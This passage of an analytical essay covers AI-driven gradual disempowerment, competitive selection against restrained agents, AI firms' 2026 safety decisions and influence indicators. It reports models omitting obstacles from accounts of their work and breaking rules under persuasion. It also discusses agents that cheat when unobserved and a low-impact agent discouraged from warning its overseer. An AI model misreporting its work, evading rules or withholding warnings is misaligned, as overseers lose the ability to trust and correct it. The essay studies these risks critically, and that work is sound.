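If X had used such a penalty in 2023, it might have detected some of the change that Gauthier and colleagues found, since following activist accounts probably reflects a change in what people want to read. But the penalty would miss a user changing their mind about Ukraine while still enjoying the same kinds of posts.

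The penalty also doesn't depend on the direction in which people move. If 500 users become more conservative and 500 become more liberal by the same amount, the total penalty is the same as if all 1,000 become more conservative, but the effect on an election is very different. Carroll and colleagues suggest forecasting the tastes of the whole population before releasing a recommender. Someone looking at that forecast could see a one-sided shift that the individual penalties don't distinguish from a balanced one.

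Releasing a new version could also restart the count, as it would for a running total kept inside the permit agent. The method estimates a new recommender's effect on existing users from the time it takes over, so it leaves out how earlier recommenders influenced them. Comparing against random posts would not fix this, because the comparison would still start with users whom the earlier versions had changed.

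### Where the comparison breaks down

The feed experiments give only limited support to fears about a society-wide loss of influence. Effects may differ between platforms, and the X experiment covers one algorithm during one summer. People also change their opinions for good reasons, so a conservative or liberal shift isn't by itself a loss of influence. Disempowerment depends on whether people can still form and act on their own views, which none of these experiments measured.

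Pricing algorithms provide stronger evidence that separate systems can have a joint effect, but the harm they cause is easier to identify. Economists can compare rents with the competitive price, and renters who pay too much have a reason to complain. The head of the permit office gives up her own influence, likes the result and has no similar benchmark.

Both technologies also left some decisions to people. Landlords can reject a recommended rent, and X users still decide how to vote. The people who studied or challenged these systems were largely independent of them. Assad and colleagues published their first results about three years after the German software became widely available, and Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation, using a setting that let people choose their feed. If AI systems also did most of the research, prosecution and judging, people would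 have fewer independent ways to discover or respond to an aggregate effect.

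## Competition against agents that hold back

Suppose a designer builds an agent for a permit office that leaves one file in ten to the caseworkers, enough to keep them in practice. The head of the office can buy this agent or one that handles every file. If the second saves her more money, she has a reason to choose it, and so does the head of every other office in the same position.

### The selection argument

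An agent with an impact penalty does less than one without, or costs more for the same work, so users and firms tend to choose agents without the penalty. Developers who lose customers this way weaken or remove the penalty. Eventually, most agents in use have no penalty, even if careful designers built many that had one.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about human oversight. They expect firms that keep strict oversight to fall behind firms that let AI decide, perhaps so far that they can't compete. They also give two reasons why the gap may grow. Employers pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but have few such costs for AI. And once firms expect to automate a task, they stop training people to do it. If the permit office closed its trainee posts now, having a person check a file would cost more in five years.

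Competition of this kind works against costly safeguards, but a safeguard that costs the customer nothing can survive. It is hard to penalise displacing people without raising the customer's costs, because the customer wants to save money by replacing the workers the penalty would keep in their jobs.

### A model of market share

Let p be the share of offices whose agent has a penalty. The odds of finding such an agent in an office are p/(1 − p), so a half share means odds of 1. If the odds fall by a fraction s every quarter, then after n quarters

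pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = (1 − s)ⁿ · p₀/(1 − p₀)

With s = 5%, the odds after five years are 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The share is then 0.36/1.36, or about 26%. The table starts from a half share each time:

| Fall in the odds each quarter | Share after 1 year | Share after 5 years | Share after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 45% | 40% |
| 5% | 45% | 26% | 11% |
| 10% | 40% | 11% | 1% |

If every penalized agent leaves a tenth of the files to people and the others leave none, people handle 5% of the files across all these offices at the start. At s = 5%, their share falls to 2.6% after five years.

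The continued decline depends on the assumption that the disadvantage compounds. If the odds fell by 5% only once, the share would settle at about 49%. A lasting preference for unpenalized agents isn't enough either. If 45% of buyers choose a penalized agent every time they buy, the share settles at 45%. For the share to keep falling, something has to keep adding to the unpenalized agents' advantage, for example if offices that save more money expand, or if developers with more customers improve their agents faster.

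The decline can also stall. If a scandal involving unpenalized agents raised the odds by 23% once a year, it would cancel four quarterly falls of 5%. Some buyers may also never give up the penalty. If a fifth of the offices kept it, say those that handle dangerous buildings, the total share would be about 34% after five years instead of 26%, and it could never drop below 20%.

### Natural selection among AI systems

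Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a reason to expect the advantage to persist. He uses evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: the members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or reproduction, so permit agents would meet them if suppliers sold different designs, based each new version on the last, and copied whichever design sold best.

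Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how a trait's frequency changes in any such population. For the share of agents with a penalty, it is

change in share = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄

Here z is 1 for an agent with a penalty and 0 for one without, w is the factor by which an agent's use grows in a quarter, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the change in z from an agent to its next version. The covariance term measures the effect of customers switching agents, and the other term measures the effect of developers removing the penalty. Suppose half the agents have a penalty, and use of those agents shrinks by 5% in a quarter while use of the others holds steady. Switching then lowers the share of use that goes to agents with a penalty by 1.3 percentage points. If developers also remove the penalty from 2% of the agents that have it, the share falls by another percentage point.

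Hendrycks explains why restrained agents would spread more slowly by comparing an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has every option the first has, and more. Even if it rarely breaks the law, it will do better than the first when doing so is advantageous.

This argument holds if other people treat the two agents alike, since the best choice from a longer list can't be worse than the best choice from a shorter one. But a builder might refuse to share confidential plans with an office whose agent will break the rules when nobody is looking. The office then loses access to those plans because its agent can cheat, and the restrained agent may do better overall.

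Hendrycks calls the traits that would spread "selfish", though an AI can have them without a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the word for any trait that expands AI systems' influence at people's expense. One example is an AI that helps people build a successor that is more intelligent but that they understand less well.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, one AI is easy to switch off and another is part of an organisation's daily operations. People are more likely to switch off the first, so the second persists. This matters especially for fallback capacity, because an agent that keeps the caseworkers in practice is easier to cancel. Suppose 8% of offices cancel that agent each quarter, 3% cancel an agent that lets skills lapse, and neither wins new customers. The ratio of offices using the first agent to offices using the second then falls by about 5% a quarter,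 even if both agents do equally good work.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, performed better and were much harder to understand. This shows developers accepting less transparency for more capability, but it is weaker evidence about penalties, because Deep Blue's transparency came with the method. Nobody had paid to add it as a safeguard and then removed it to win customers.

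### When another agent will do the work

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition could exclude people without any one company causing it. In Critch's story, firms buy software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated firms trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs no human input. They sell people goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to argue in court that they do harm. By the time people realise the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too much to stop them.

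Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up instead of falling behind. Both versions end the same way as the original. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others continue and that person catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to keep one person from reaching the restaurant.

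These stories illustrate why one agent's refusal may change little, though they can't establish how likely the outcome is. If nine suppliers out of ten sold agents that refused to take over the zoning checks, the head of the permit office could buy from the tenth. The refusals would delay her and might make her reconsider. They would matter more if the tenth supplier's agent were much worse, or if there were no tenth supplier. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who gave Critch input on the idea, recommends examining such features of a market, including monopolies, regulation and unions, before looking at particular firms.

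Critch thinks it is valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give agents strong preferences against marginalizing people and to reduce competitive pressure. He also notes research on industries that raced towards higher or middling safety standards, so competition doesn't always lower them.

### What restraint costs

Restraint reduced agents' performance by widely varying amounts in simulations. The agent that returned the factory key lost one point, while Carroll and colleagues' penalized recommender lost about 30% of engagement.

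None of these figures directly measures how many customers would be lost, because that depends on how much buyers care about the difference. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported cost savings from AI below 10%. A buyer who is already disappointed may not want an agent that saves less on purpose. But if an unrestricted agent cuts an office's costs by 10% and a penalized one achieves nine-tenths of that, the difference is one percentage point of the budget, which a modest benefit elsewhere could outweigh.

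OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026 with stricter default limits on cybersecurity requests, because both are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the models are less useful than the earlier GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work. These limits restrict which requests a model will answer, so they are only a rough guide to how much less useful an impact penalty would make an agent.

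Restraint and usefulness can also improve together. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) covers a model that costs half as much as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, and makes fewer errors. OpenAI says the new model is also more likely to stay within the scope of its task and to be honest about what it couldn't do. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own model, but it is plausible because customers don't want an agent that strays from its task.

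### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026) reports that the new version of the company's safety policy replaced the pledge with nonbinding goals and regular risk reports, and presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

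*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) argues that Kaplan's logic is worrying because it is sound and still led a safety-focused company to give up its founding promise. Kaplan's reasoning is very close to the selection argument. But Anthropic gave up a promise about its future conduct, which is weaker evidence for that argument than removing a safeguard already in use would be.

Later that year, the company did change a safeguard already in use. In June it announced that it would keep customers' prompts and responses from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to help detect cyberattacks. Metz (2026), in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes the company's warning that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Customers complained, and OpenAI offers eligible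 customers of its most advanced models the option of having no data kept.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published on 1 September, announced a replacement designed with more than 100 customers. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable without Anthropic keeping their data. The early version arrived on 23 November. Customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but on their own cloud service under their own encryption keys. Metz explains that Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of an attack and alerts both parties. Anthropic can't read the data, and the customer decides how to respond.

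*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the change as a retreat. In one respect it is, because Anthropic is less able to investigate an attack than it wanted to be. But under the selection argument, a burdensome safeguard should disappear, and this one survived in a less burdensome form.

It isn't clear how many customers Anthropic lost because of the original rule. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the prospectus the company filed in October before going public, lists the retention rule as one possible reason, along with unpopular models, a strong rival in GPT-6 Astra and a seasonal dip. It also concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development unilaterally, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals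 unless its AI can improve its AI.

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

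The delay lasted less than two months, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Infobae reports that both GPT-6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles when they describe their work, and that they were easier to persuade to break their rules in early tests. OpenAI has since adjusted when the models refuse, and says it is investigating the omissions. So at least part of the reporting problem remains, although the comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 improves on the shelved model.

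### When buyers prefer restraint

OpenAI's delay suggests that a company can have commercial reasons for restraint, and liability could be one of several. Suppose an unrestricted agent saves a city $100,000 a year more than a penalized one, but has a 2% chance each year of issuing a batch of unlawful permits, compared with 0.5% for the penalized agent. If such a batch leads to $8 million in claims, the extra risk costs the city an average of $120,000 a year, which makes the penalized agent $20,000 a year cheaper overall. Insurance would make the cost of the extra risk easier to see, because the city would pay it every year in its premium instead of discovering it after an accident.

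If the supplier has to pay the claims, it has the same reason to build a more careful agent. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns investors that people could sue over harm its models cause. But a developer doesn't get the full benefit of being careful. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026) reports that the filing also warns that a serious incident at any frontier AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation. A careful company can therefore pay for its own safeguards and still suffer from a rival's accident, so it also has a reason to want rules that bind its rivals.

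Procurement rules can make restraint a condition of sale. A city could buy only agents that keep readable records and leave some files for people to handle, and suppliers without such an agent would lose the contract. Large buyers have power over suppliers, but they won't necessarily use it to encourage caution. The US government had blacklisted Anthropic twice by June 2026, and Fortune (2026) described this as a risk that investors would have to price before the company's share sale.

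A company's legal form can let it accept lower profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. This protects managers from shareholders who would prefer more profit and less caution, but customers can still leave.

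### Damage to the customer and loss of influence

Liability and insurance mainly reward an agent for avoiding damage somebody can identify and claim for. If the permit agent deletes the city's files, the city knows what it lost and whom to sue. Similarly, renters could sue over pricing software because they had paid too much. But if the caseworkers lose their skills because the head asked the agent to do their work, no court has an obvious victim to compensate, since the head consented and the applicants got faster permits. Staying within scope doesn't prevent this either, because an agent that takes over all 40 types of task on the head's orders never leaves its scope.

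Customers have some interest in keeping staff who can work without the agent. A city that needs to issue permits during an outage may pay for an agent that keeps its caseworkers in practice. Insurers could have a stronger interest. An insurer that covered 1,000 offices using the same agent would face 1,000 claims at once if the agent failed, so it might charge less to offices that could carry on by hand. But if offices can quickly switch to another supplier's agent, both the city and the insurer have much less reason to pay for human skills.

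The rest of the loss falls on other people. Suppose each of 1,000 cities saves $100,000 by a full handover, and each handover weakens people's influence over government, a loss they would value at $150,000 in total. If that loss is spread evenly over the cities, each city bears only $150 of the loss from its own handover, so it gains by going ahead. But if all 1,000 do the same, each saves $100,000 and loses $150,000. Making the agent more predictable wouldn't change this calculation, and neither would holding each city liable for damage to its own residents.

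Suppliers also earn more as delegation spreads, even if they have told investors that the effects of regular use are uncertain. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus on how individual users "seed adoption" that spreads to teams and then to whole organisations. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that the effects of regular use on cognitive development and social behaviour are not yet fully understood.

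Public procurement could do more than the other mechanisms, because a city council buys the agent on behalf of some of the people who stand to lose influence. The council could decide that leaving one file in ten to the caseworkers is worth a higher price. But it would pay the extra from this year's budget, while much of the benefit would go to residents of other cities and to later councils.

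## Whether good design of single agents could be enough

Researchers disagree about whether people would keep their influence if competition did not eliminate careful designs and every agent in use were ideally designed. They disagree partly about what a well-designed agent would do and partly about how much control people have over institutions today.

### The case that aligned agents would be enough

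Most of this debate loosely calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its developers or users want. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the convincing stories of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He can imagine aligned AI displacing everyone, but guesses, without giving a calculation, that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

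He argues that if wages disappear, the income from production goes to whoever owns the machines, who by default are humans. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could add computing power so quickly that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. States could also tax AI income at more than 50%. Owners could have an AI invest their capital for them, and consumers could refuse culture that harms them.

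Davidson makes a similar argument about political office. A truthful AI would tell a president or chief executive that the current course leads to disaster. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. He therefore finds it hard to see how these leaders would lose power against their will. Since the loss would be slow, people could also study it as it happened and respond with better tools than they have today.

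He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because developers would put millions of AI systems to work on alignment research. If those systems were aligned enough to make progress, each generation would help improve the next. If they secretly sabotaged the research, the problem would be the older danger of AI seeking power. If they merely lacked the motivation to help, people would probably notice.

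This argument is strong for the few hundred people who run leading companies and states, but much weaker for everyone else, as Davidson accepts, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. He suggests that states could tax AI, distribute the money to everyone, and legally require people to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on the government renewing it every year. But states would have to pass that law while most people still had enough influence to demand it, and no property of an AI agent ensures that this would happen.

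### Whose wishes the AI follows

Jan Kulveit, the original paper's lead author, replied to Davidson's notes in the comments. He doesn't think the convincing scenarios require misalignment in the ordinary sense, where an aligned AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. They would require it only if "aligned" meant something far more demanding, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

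Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution rather than the person who nominally runs it. A government's AI systems would be loyal to the state in general, and officials would rubber-stamp what the systems prepared. Aligning them to a particular person instead, such as the US president, would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. If he is right, the safeguards that stop one person from controlling the government's AI could also leave no human in control of it.

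His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs from about the 13th century. The king once had a lot of control over the money. Officials still collect it in his name, but he no longer decides how much they take or how it is spent. A commenter on Davidson's notes objects that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew that. This is a fair objection to using kings as an example of a gradual, peaceful loss, but the example still shows that formal authority can outlast real control.

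Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Others add that directors and shareholders want to keep their power and can vote to do so out of self-interest alone. Kulveit answers that people at the top already serve their organisations more than they direct them. For instance, a chief executive who stops pursuing growth may soon lose the job. Neither side offers measurements, although researchers could already study how much leaders control their institutions.

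Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about property. Kulveit points out that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, so people who live on capital need the state more. Davidson replies that ownership already depends entirely on the state. But losing that protection is riskier for people without wages, because they might not be able to recover if they lose their savings.

### An AI as an extension of its user

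Some people think corrigibility would solve the problem directly. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a corrigible agent as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. On this view, such an AI is part of the user, like a prosthetic leg, whereas an independent agent is more like a team of servants carrying the user in a chair. Giving someone a corrigible AI would therefore increase that person's power. Supporters acknowledge that corrigibility is still mostly a concept and that nobody has a full technical plan for building it.

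Carey and Everitt define a formal version, called shutdown instructability, and show that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. The condition about influence matters as much as the one about obedience, since it should rule out an advisor that flatters people to make them rely on it, like the one in Oberman's model.

In the permit office, however, the overseer is the head. A corrigible agent would take over the zoning checks on her orders and give them back on her orders. The caseworkers and applicants give it no orders, so its obedience doesn't protect them. It doesn't fully protect the head either. By month 40, the agent would still stop if she ordered it to, but she would be left with 1,000 applications and nobody able to check them.

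People who use a prosthetic leg can't walk without it, but this seldom worries anyone, because the leg belongs to them and nobody else can change how it moves. The supplier of a permit agent, however, can change how the agent behaves or withdraw it. Corrigibility would make the agent a better extension of the head only if she, and not the supplier, had the final say over it.

### Asking for advice and acting on it

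A simpler argument is that before a company or government adopts a new arrangement, its leaders will ask an AI what is likely to happen. If a wise and truthful AI tells them they will lose all their power, self-interest alone will lead them to choose something else. In a more ambitious version, everyone has an AI representative that can use the same strategies as anyone else's, so each person keeps roughly the share of wealth they started with.

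Leaders don't always want good advice, though. One participant in the debate gives the example of Hugo Chávez, who as president of Venezuela could have consulted the world's best economists, but adopted price controls anyway. People can also choose advisors who agree with them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to potentially distorting conversations, which suggests that some would choose AI advisors in the same way.

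Davidson develops this possibility when he tries to argue the other side. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and developers stop offering truthful AI on subjects where the truth makes the developers look bad. Eventually the companies believe their own claims, so even their owners have nobody to warn them. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks it unlikely because developers' employees would have strong reasons to want truthful models and could use them internally.

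Someone may also get good advice but be unable to act on it. Suppose the city lays off a caseworker because the agent now does her job. Her AI may correctly tell her that people like her are losing influence. But she has no labour to withhold and few savings to invest, and the city's systems may be far more capable than hers. Her AI can advise her to vote or organise with others, which could work well while elections still decide who governs. But her power to change things would come from the elections, and the AI would only help her use it.

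Some people have the power to act on a warning, including the heads of the leading AI companies. Even if they all follow good advice, they may still end up worse off.

### Two firms with honest advisors

Suppose two competing firms, A and B, each decide whether to keep people in charge or delegate all decisions to AI. The payoffs below are yearly and cover everything the owners care about, including control of their firm. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

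| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| A delegates | 13, 5 | 7, 7 |

A's advisor is honest and cares only about A's owners. Delegating raises A's payoff from 10 to 13 if B keeps people in charge, and from 5 to 7 if B also delegates. So the advisor recommends delegating regardless of what B does, and B's advisor recommends the same. Both may correctly warn that the owners will each end up with 7 when they could have had 10, but this doesn't change the best choice for either firm alone.

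This is a prisoner's dilemma, but Davidson makes the good point that the leading actors play it many times. Suppose each firm promises to keep people in charge as long as the other does, and to delegate permanently if the other breaks the promise. A firm that breaks it gains 3 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. The firm has no incentive to break the promise if its yearly discount factor γ is at least 0.5. At γ = 0.9, this holds even if the other firm would need six years to discover the cheating and respond.

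Patient owners can easily meet those conditions, but the conditions apply only if the first firm to delegate loses its advantage once the other follows. If the head start permanently brings it 11 a year, breaking the promise is rational for each firm at every γ, however patient its owners are, because 13 followed by 11 a year is always better than 10 a year. Whether aligned AI is enough could depend on how long such a lead lasts, which may differ between industries.

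Supporters of the sufficiency view also question the size of the payoffs. An aligned AI could pursue growth as hard as a rival's AI and leave people to decide only how to use the proceeds. Keeping people in charge would then slow growth very little, and A would have almost nothing to gain by delegating. This is plausible if people need to decide only a few large matters, but less so if they have to understand and approve thousands of smaller decisions that AI could make in seconds.

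Even firms or countries that want to cooperate have to check that the others are cooperating too. Davidson raises this difficulty as an objection to his own argument. One country's AI can't confirm that another country's AI will honour an agreement without inspecting that AI's code and training data. The second country refuses the inspection because it can't be sure what the first country's AI will do with the information.

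One of Kulveit's co-authors thinks the main question is whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. AI diplomats might end an arms race, but they might also compete to make threats they can't withdraw, or reject a complicated treaty for fear that it will weaken their side later. The co-author is unsure which is more likely.

The game also favors the view that good design of single agents is enough, because the firms themselves bear the whole loss. If most of the loss fell on other people, as with the 1,000 cities that each save money by a full handover, each firm might get 12 from delegating instead of 7. Better coordination between the firms' AI systems would then only help the owners delegate sooner.

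### Whether people would resist

*Why do we need social singularity?*, which Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences published in August 2026, questions the forecast of gradual disempowerment itself. He mainly objects that the scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss but none that slows it down. He argues that people appear in them as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Skilled professionals who lose their jobs to AI may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

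Jedlička expects countries to diverge as well, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point when people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology reaches any decisive threshold.

The objection is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues consider that people might use the state to protect their economic position, but they expect the growing wealth of companies that use AI to weaken such efforts. Jedlička says they discuss conflict only briefly and assume that security forces with AI could contain a revolt. A fuller account would include strikes, elections and bans that work.

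But adding resistance doesn't by itself stop the loss. Suppose that H is the share of influence people still have, and that handovers remove an amount a each year. People resist more when they have lost more, which is 1 − H, but they can resist effectively only with the influence they have left, which is H. A simple rule that includes both is

yearly change in H = −a + r · H · (1 − H)

where r is the strength of resistance. At r = 0.16, resistance restores at most 4 percentage points a year, and it does so when H is 50%. If handovers remove 3 points a year, H falls from 100% and settles at 75%. If they remove 5, resistance slows the decline but never stops it. Even in the milder case, a shock that pushed H below 25% would lead to a complete loss, because people would have too little influence left to recover.

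Jedlička has good reason to expect resistance, but as these invented numbers show, he also needs evidence that it would come early enough and with enough force. The screenwriters could bargain because studios needed their scripts, but workers whom nobody needs would have to rely on votes, public sympathy or violence. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that a gradual decline might continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

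Delegation that people request may also provoke less anger than layoffs do. Jedlička draws on reactance theory in psychology, which predicts that people push back when they feel someone is taking away a freedom they value. A weaver could see the power loom that threatened his living, whereas applicants at the permit office just get their permits sooner, and the head of the office chose the arrangement herself.

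If resistance does preserve human influence, it will be because unions, voters and regulators resisted. The critique therefore gives a reason to doubt that the loss of influence is inevitable, but it doesn't support the claim that well-designed agents alone could prevent it.

### What carries over to low-impact agents

Low-impact design requires less of an agent than alignment does. An agent with an impact penalty doesn't need to understand what people want, give them advice or care how things turn out. Several arguments that good design of single agents could be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment depend on agents that do those things.

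| Argument | What the agent has to do | Whether an impact penalty provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and officials keep their power | Refrain from taking assets or authority | Largely, if the baseline registers the gain |
| A slow loss leaves time to respond | Keep handovers reversible | Only if the penalty counts fallback capacity |
| A corrigible AI extends its user | Follow orders and accept correction | Partly, by reducing what the agent gains from resisting |
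| People with wise advisors change course | Foresee the loss and warn them | No |
| Leaders coordinate with AI's help | Negotiate and check commitments | No |

Of the arguments, the one about capital and office applies best to low-impact agents. It depends on agents not taking over their owners' wealth or authority, and a penalty on gaining power is meant to stop them from doing so. But this protects people who already have wealth or authority, such as shareholders. A low-impact agent has no reason to help a caseworker who has no assets.

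The argument from advice doesn't carry over, and an impact penalty could even discourage warnings. Suppose the permit agent predicts in month 17 that by month 40 nobody in the office will be able to check a plan. If it tells the head, she may cancel the remaining handovers, and the city will run differently for years. That is a large impact compared with a future in which the agent stays idle, so the agent loses reward for giving the warning. A designer could exempt true statements from the penalty, but an agent can still influence people a great deal by choosing which truths to mention.

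Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* treats low impact as one of five separate parts of an agent's objective, along with deference to people, preserving their access to the off switch, truthfulness, and a limited reward for the task. The parts have a strict order of priority, so no amount of success on a lower one can make up for failing a higher one. The low-impact part extends AUP. Truthfulness is a separate part because penalizing impact doesn't make an agent truthful. Even a truthful agent may say nothing about the caseworkers' skills unless somebody asks.

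Obedience and low impact conflict when the head insists on handing over every zoning check, so a designer who wants both has to decide which takes priority. If obedience does, the impact penalty can't stop a handover the head has ordered.

A low-impact agent could change the game between the two firms only by refusing full delegation. If both firms' agents refused, each firm would get 10. If only A's agent refused, A would get 5 and B would get 13. An honest advisor would therefore tell each firm to buy an agent that doesn't refuse, so even with the penalty, the firms would face the same dilemma when choosing their agents.

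## Measuring human influence across a society

A government could limit delegation to AI for all firms at once, so that none gains by delegating first. It would then need influence indicators, which are statistics meant to track how much people still steer a sector or a society. Kulveit and colleagues propose about a dozen for the economy, culture and the state.

### What an indicator has to do

An indicator is worth limiting only if it tracks influence and not just the use of AI. For example, every permit office in a country could use AI to draft its letters, but little influence would shift to AI if people still decided each case.

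The indicator also has to change early enough for people to act on it. Suppose AI makes 10% of a certain class of decisions, and that share doubles every year. If statisticians publish the figure a year late and a new law takes two more years, AI will be making 80% of those decisions when the law takes effect. For the law to take effect before AI makes half of them, the government would have to start when the published figure was about 6%, when few people would see a problem.

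Once a limit depends on an indicator, firms will want to report favourable numbers, so the indicator has to be hard to manipulate. Somebody also has to defend the chosen threshold against firms that want a looser one. Kulveit and colleagues list where such thresholds lie as an open research question. For now, a rule that AI may make at most 30% of some set of decisions would be a political compromise unsupported by research.

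### Income, spending and corporate decisions

The economic indicators have the best data. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures from the University of Groningen and the University of California, Davis, which put labour's share of US gross domestic product (GDP) at around 60%, where it has stayed for over a century. They also cite Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis figures that put consumer spending at around 70% of GDP. Both sources date from 2024, so the figures predate most of the recent growth in AI agents.

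Labour's share of GDP can fall while workers get richer. If GDP triples from 100 to 300 and wages rise from 60 to 90, workers earn 50% more but their share drops from 60% to 30%. The share can also stay level while workers lose their influence, as when the caseworkers in the permit office keep their salaries but sign whatever the agent prepares. Consumer spending is a similarly imperfect measure of influence, because a purchase counts as consumer spending whether a person or an AI assistant chose the product.

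Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. That would help show where the money goes when wages fall, but AI is often far cheaper than the people it replaces. A company that replaces $1 million of wages with a $20,000 subscription adds only $20,000 to AI's share, and the rest goes to profits or lower prices. AI could therefore take over most of the work in an economy and still account for only a small share of GDP.

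Two other proposed measures come closer to measuring control: the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes. Kulveit and colleagues give no current value for either, and ordinary business records are a poor source for both. Bank records show which account paid an invoice but not whether a person considered the payment. If the head of the permit office lets her agent spend up to $50,000 a year, the unsupervised amount is either everything the agent spends or nothing, depending on whether approving the budget counts as supervision. Board minutes have the same weakness, because they show a vote on each decision even when the board adopts every recommendation its AI makes.

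AI companies hold some relevant data. In its January *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) estimated how much autonomy people gave Claude in November 2025 by having Claude answer questions about anonymized transcripts. The estimate covers only Anthropic's products, and a transcript rarely shows whether a decision was important to the company using Claude.

### Culture and the state

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely consumed content AI creates and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. They give no current values for these measures either. For software, though, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accounts for 4.5% of public commits (saved changes to code) on the website GitHub, or 2.6 million a week.

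A count of AI-made works shows how much AI produces but not how much of it reaches people. If AI made 90 of every 100 new songs but listeners spent 99% of their time on the other ten, AI's share would be 90% by output and 1% by listening. The listening share is more useful, and streaming services could calculate it if they could reliably identify AI-made songs. It would still miss the influence of a recommender that determines which human-made songs become popular.

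The political indicators include the complexity of legislation, a proxy for whether people can understand the law, and AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and the security services. Complexity is fairly easy to estimate because statutes are public and researchers can count their words and cross-references. But a short, clear law requiring officials to follow the software's assessment would transfer more influence to the software than a thousand pages of tax rules written by people would.

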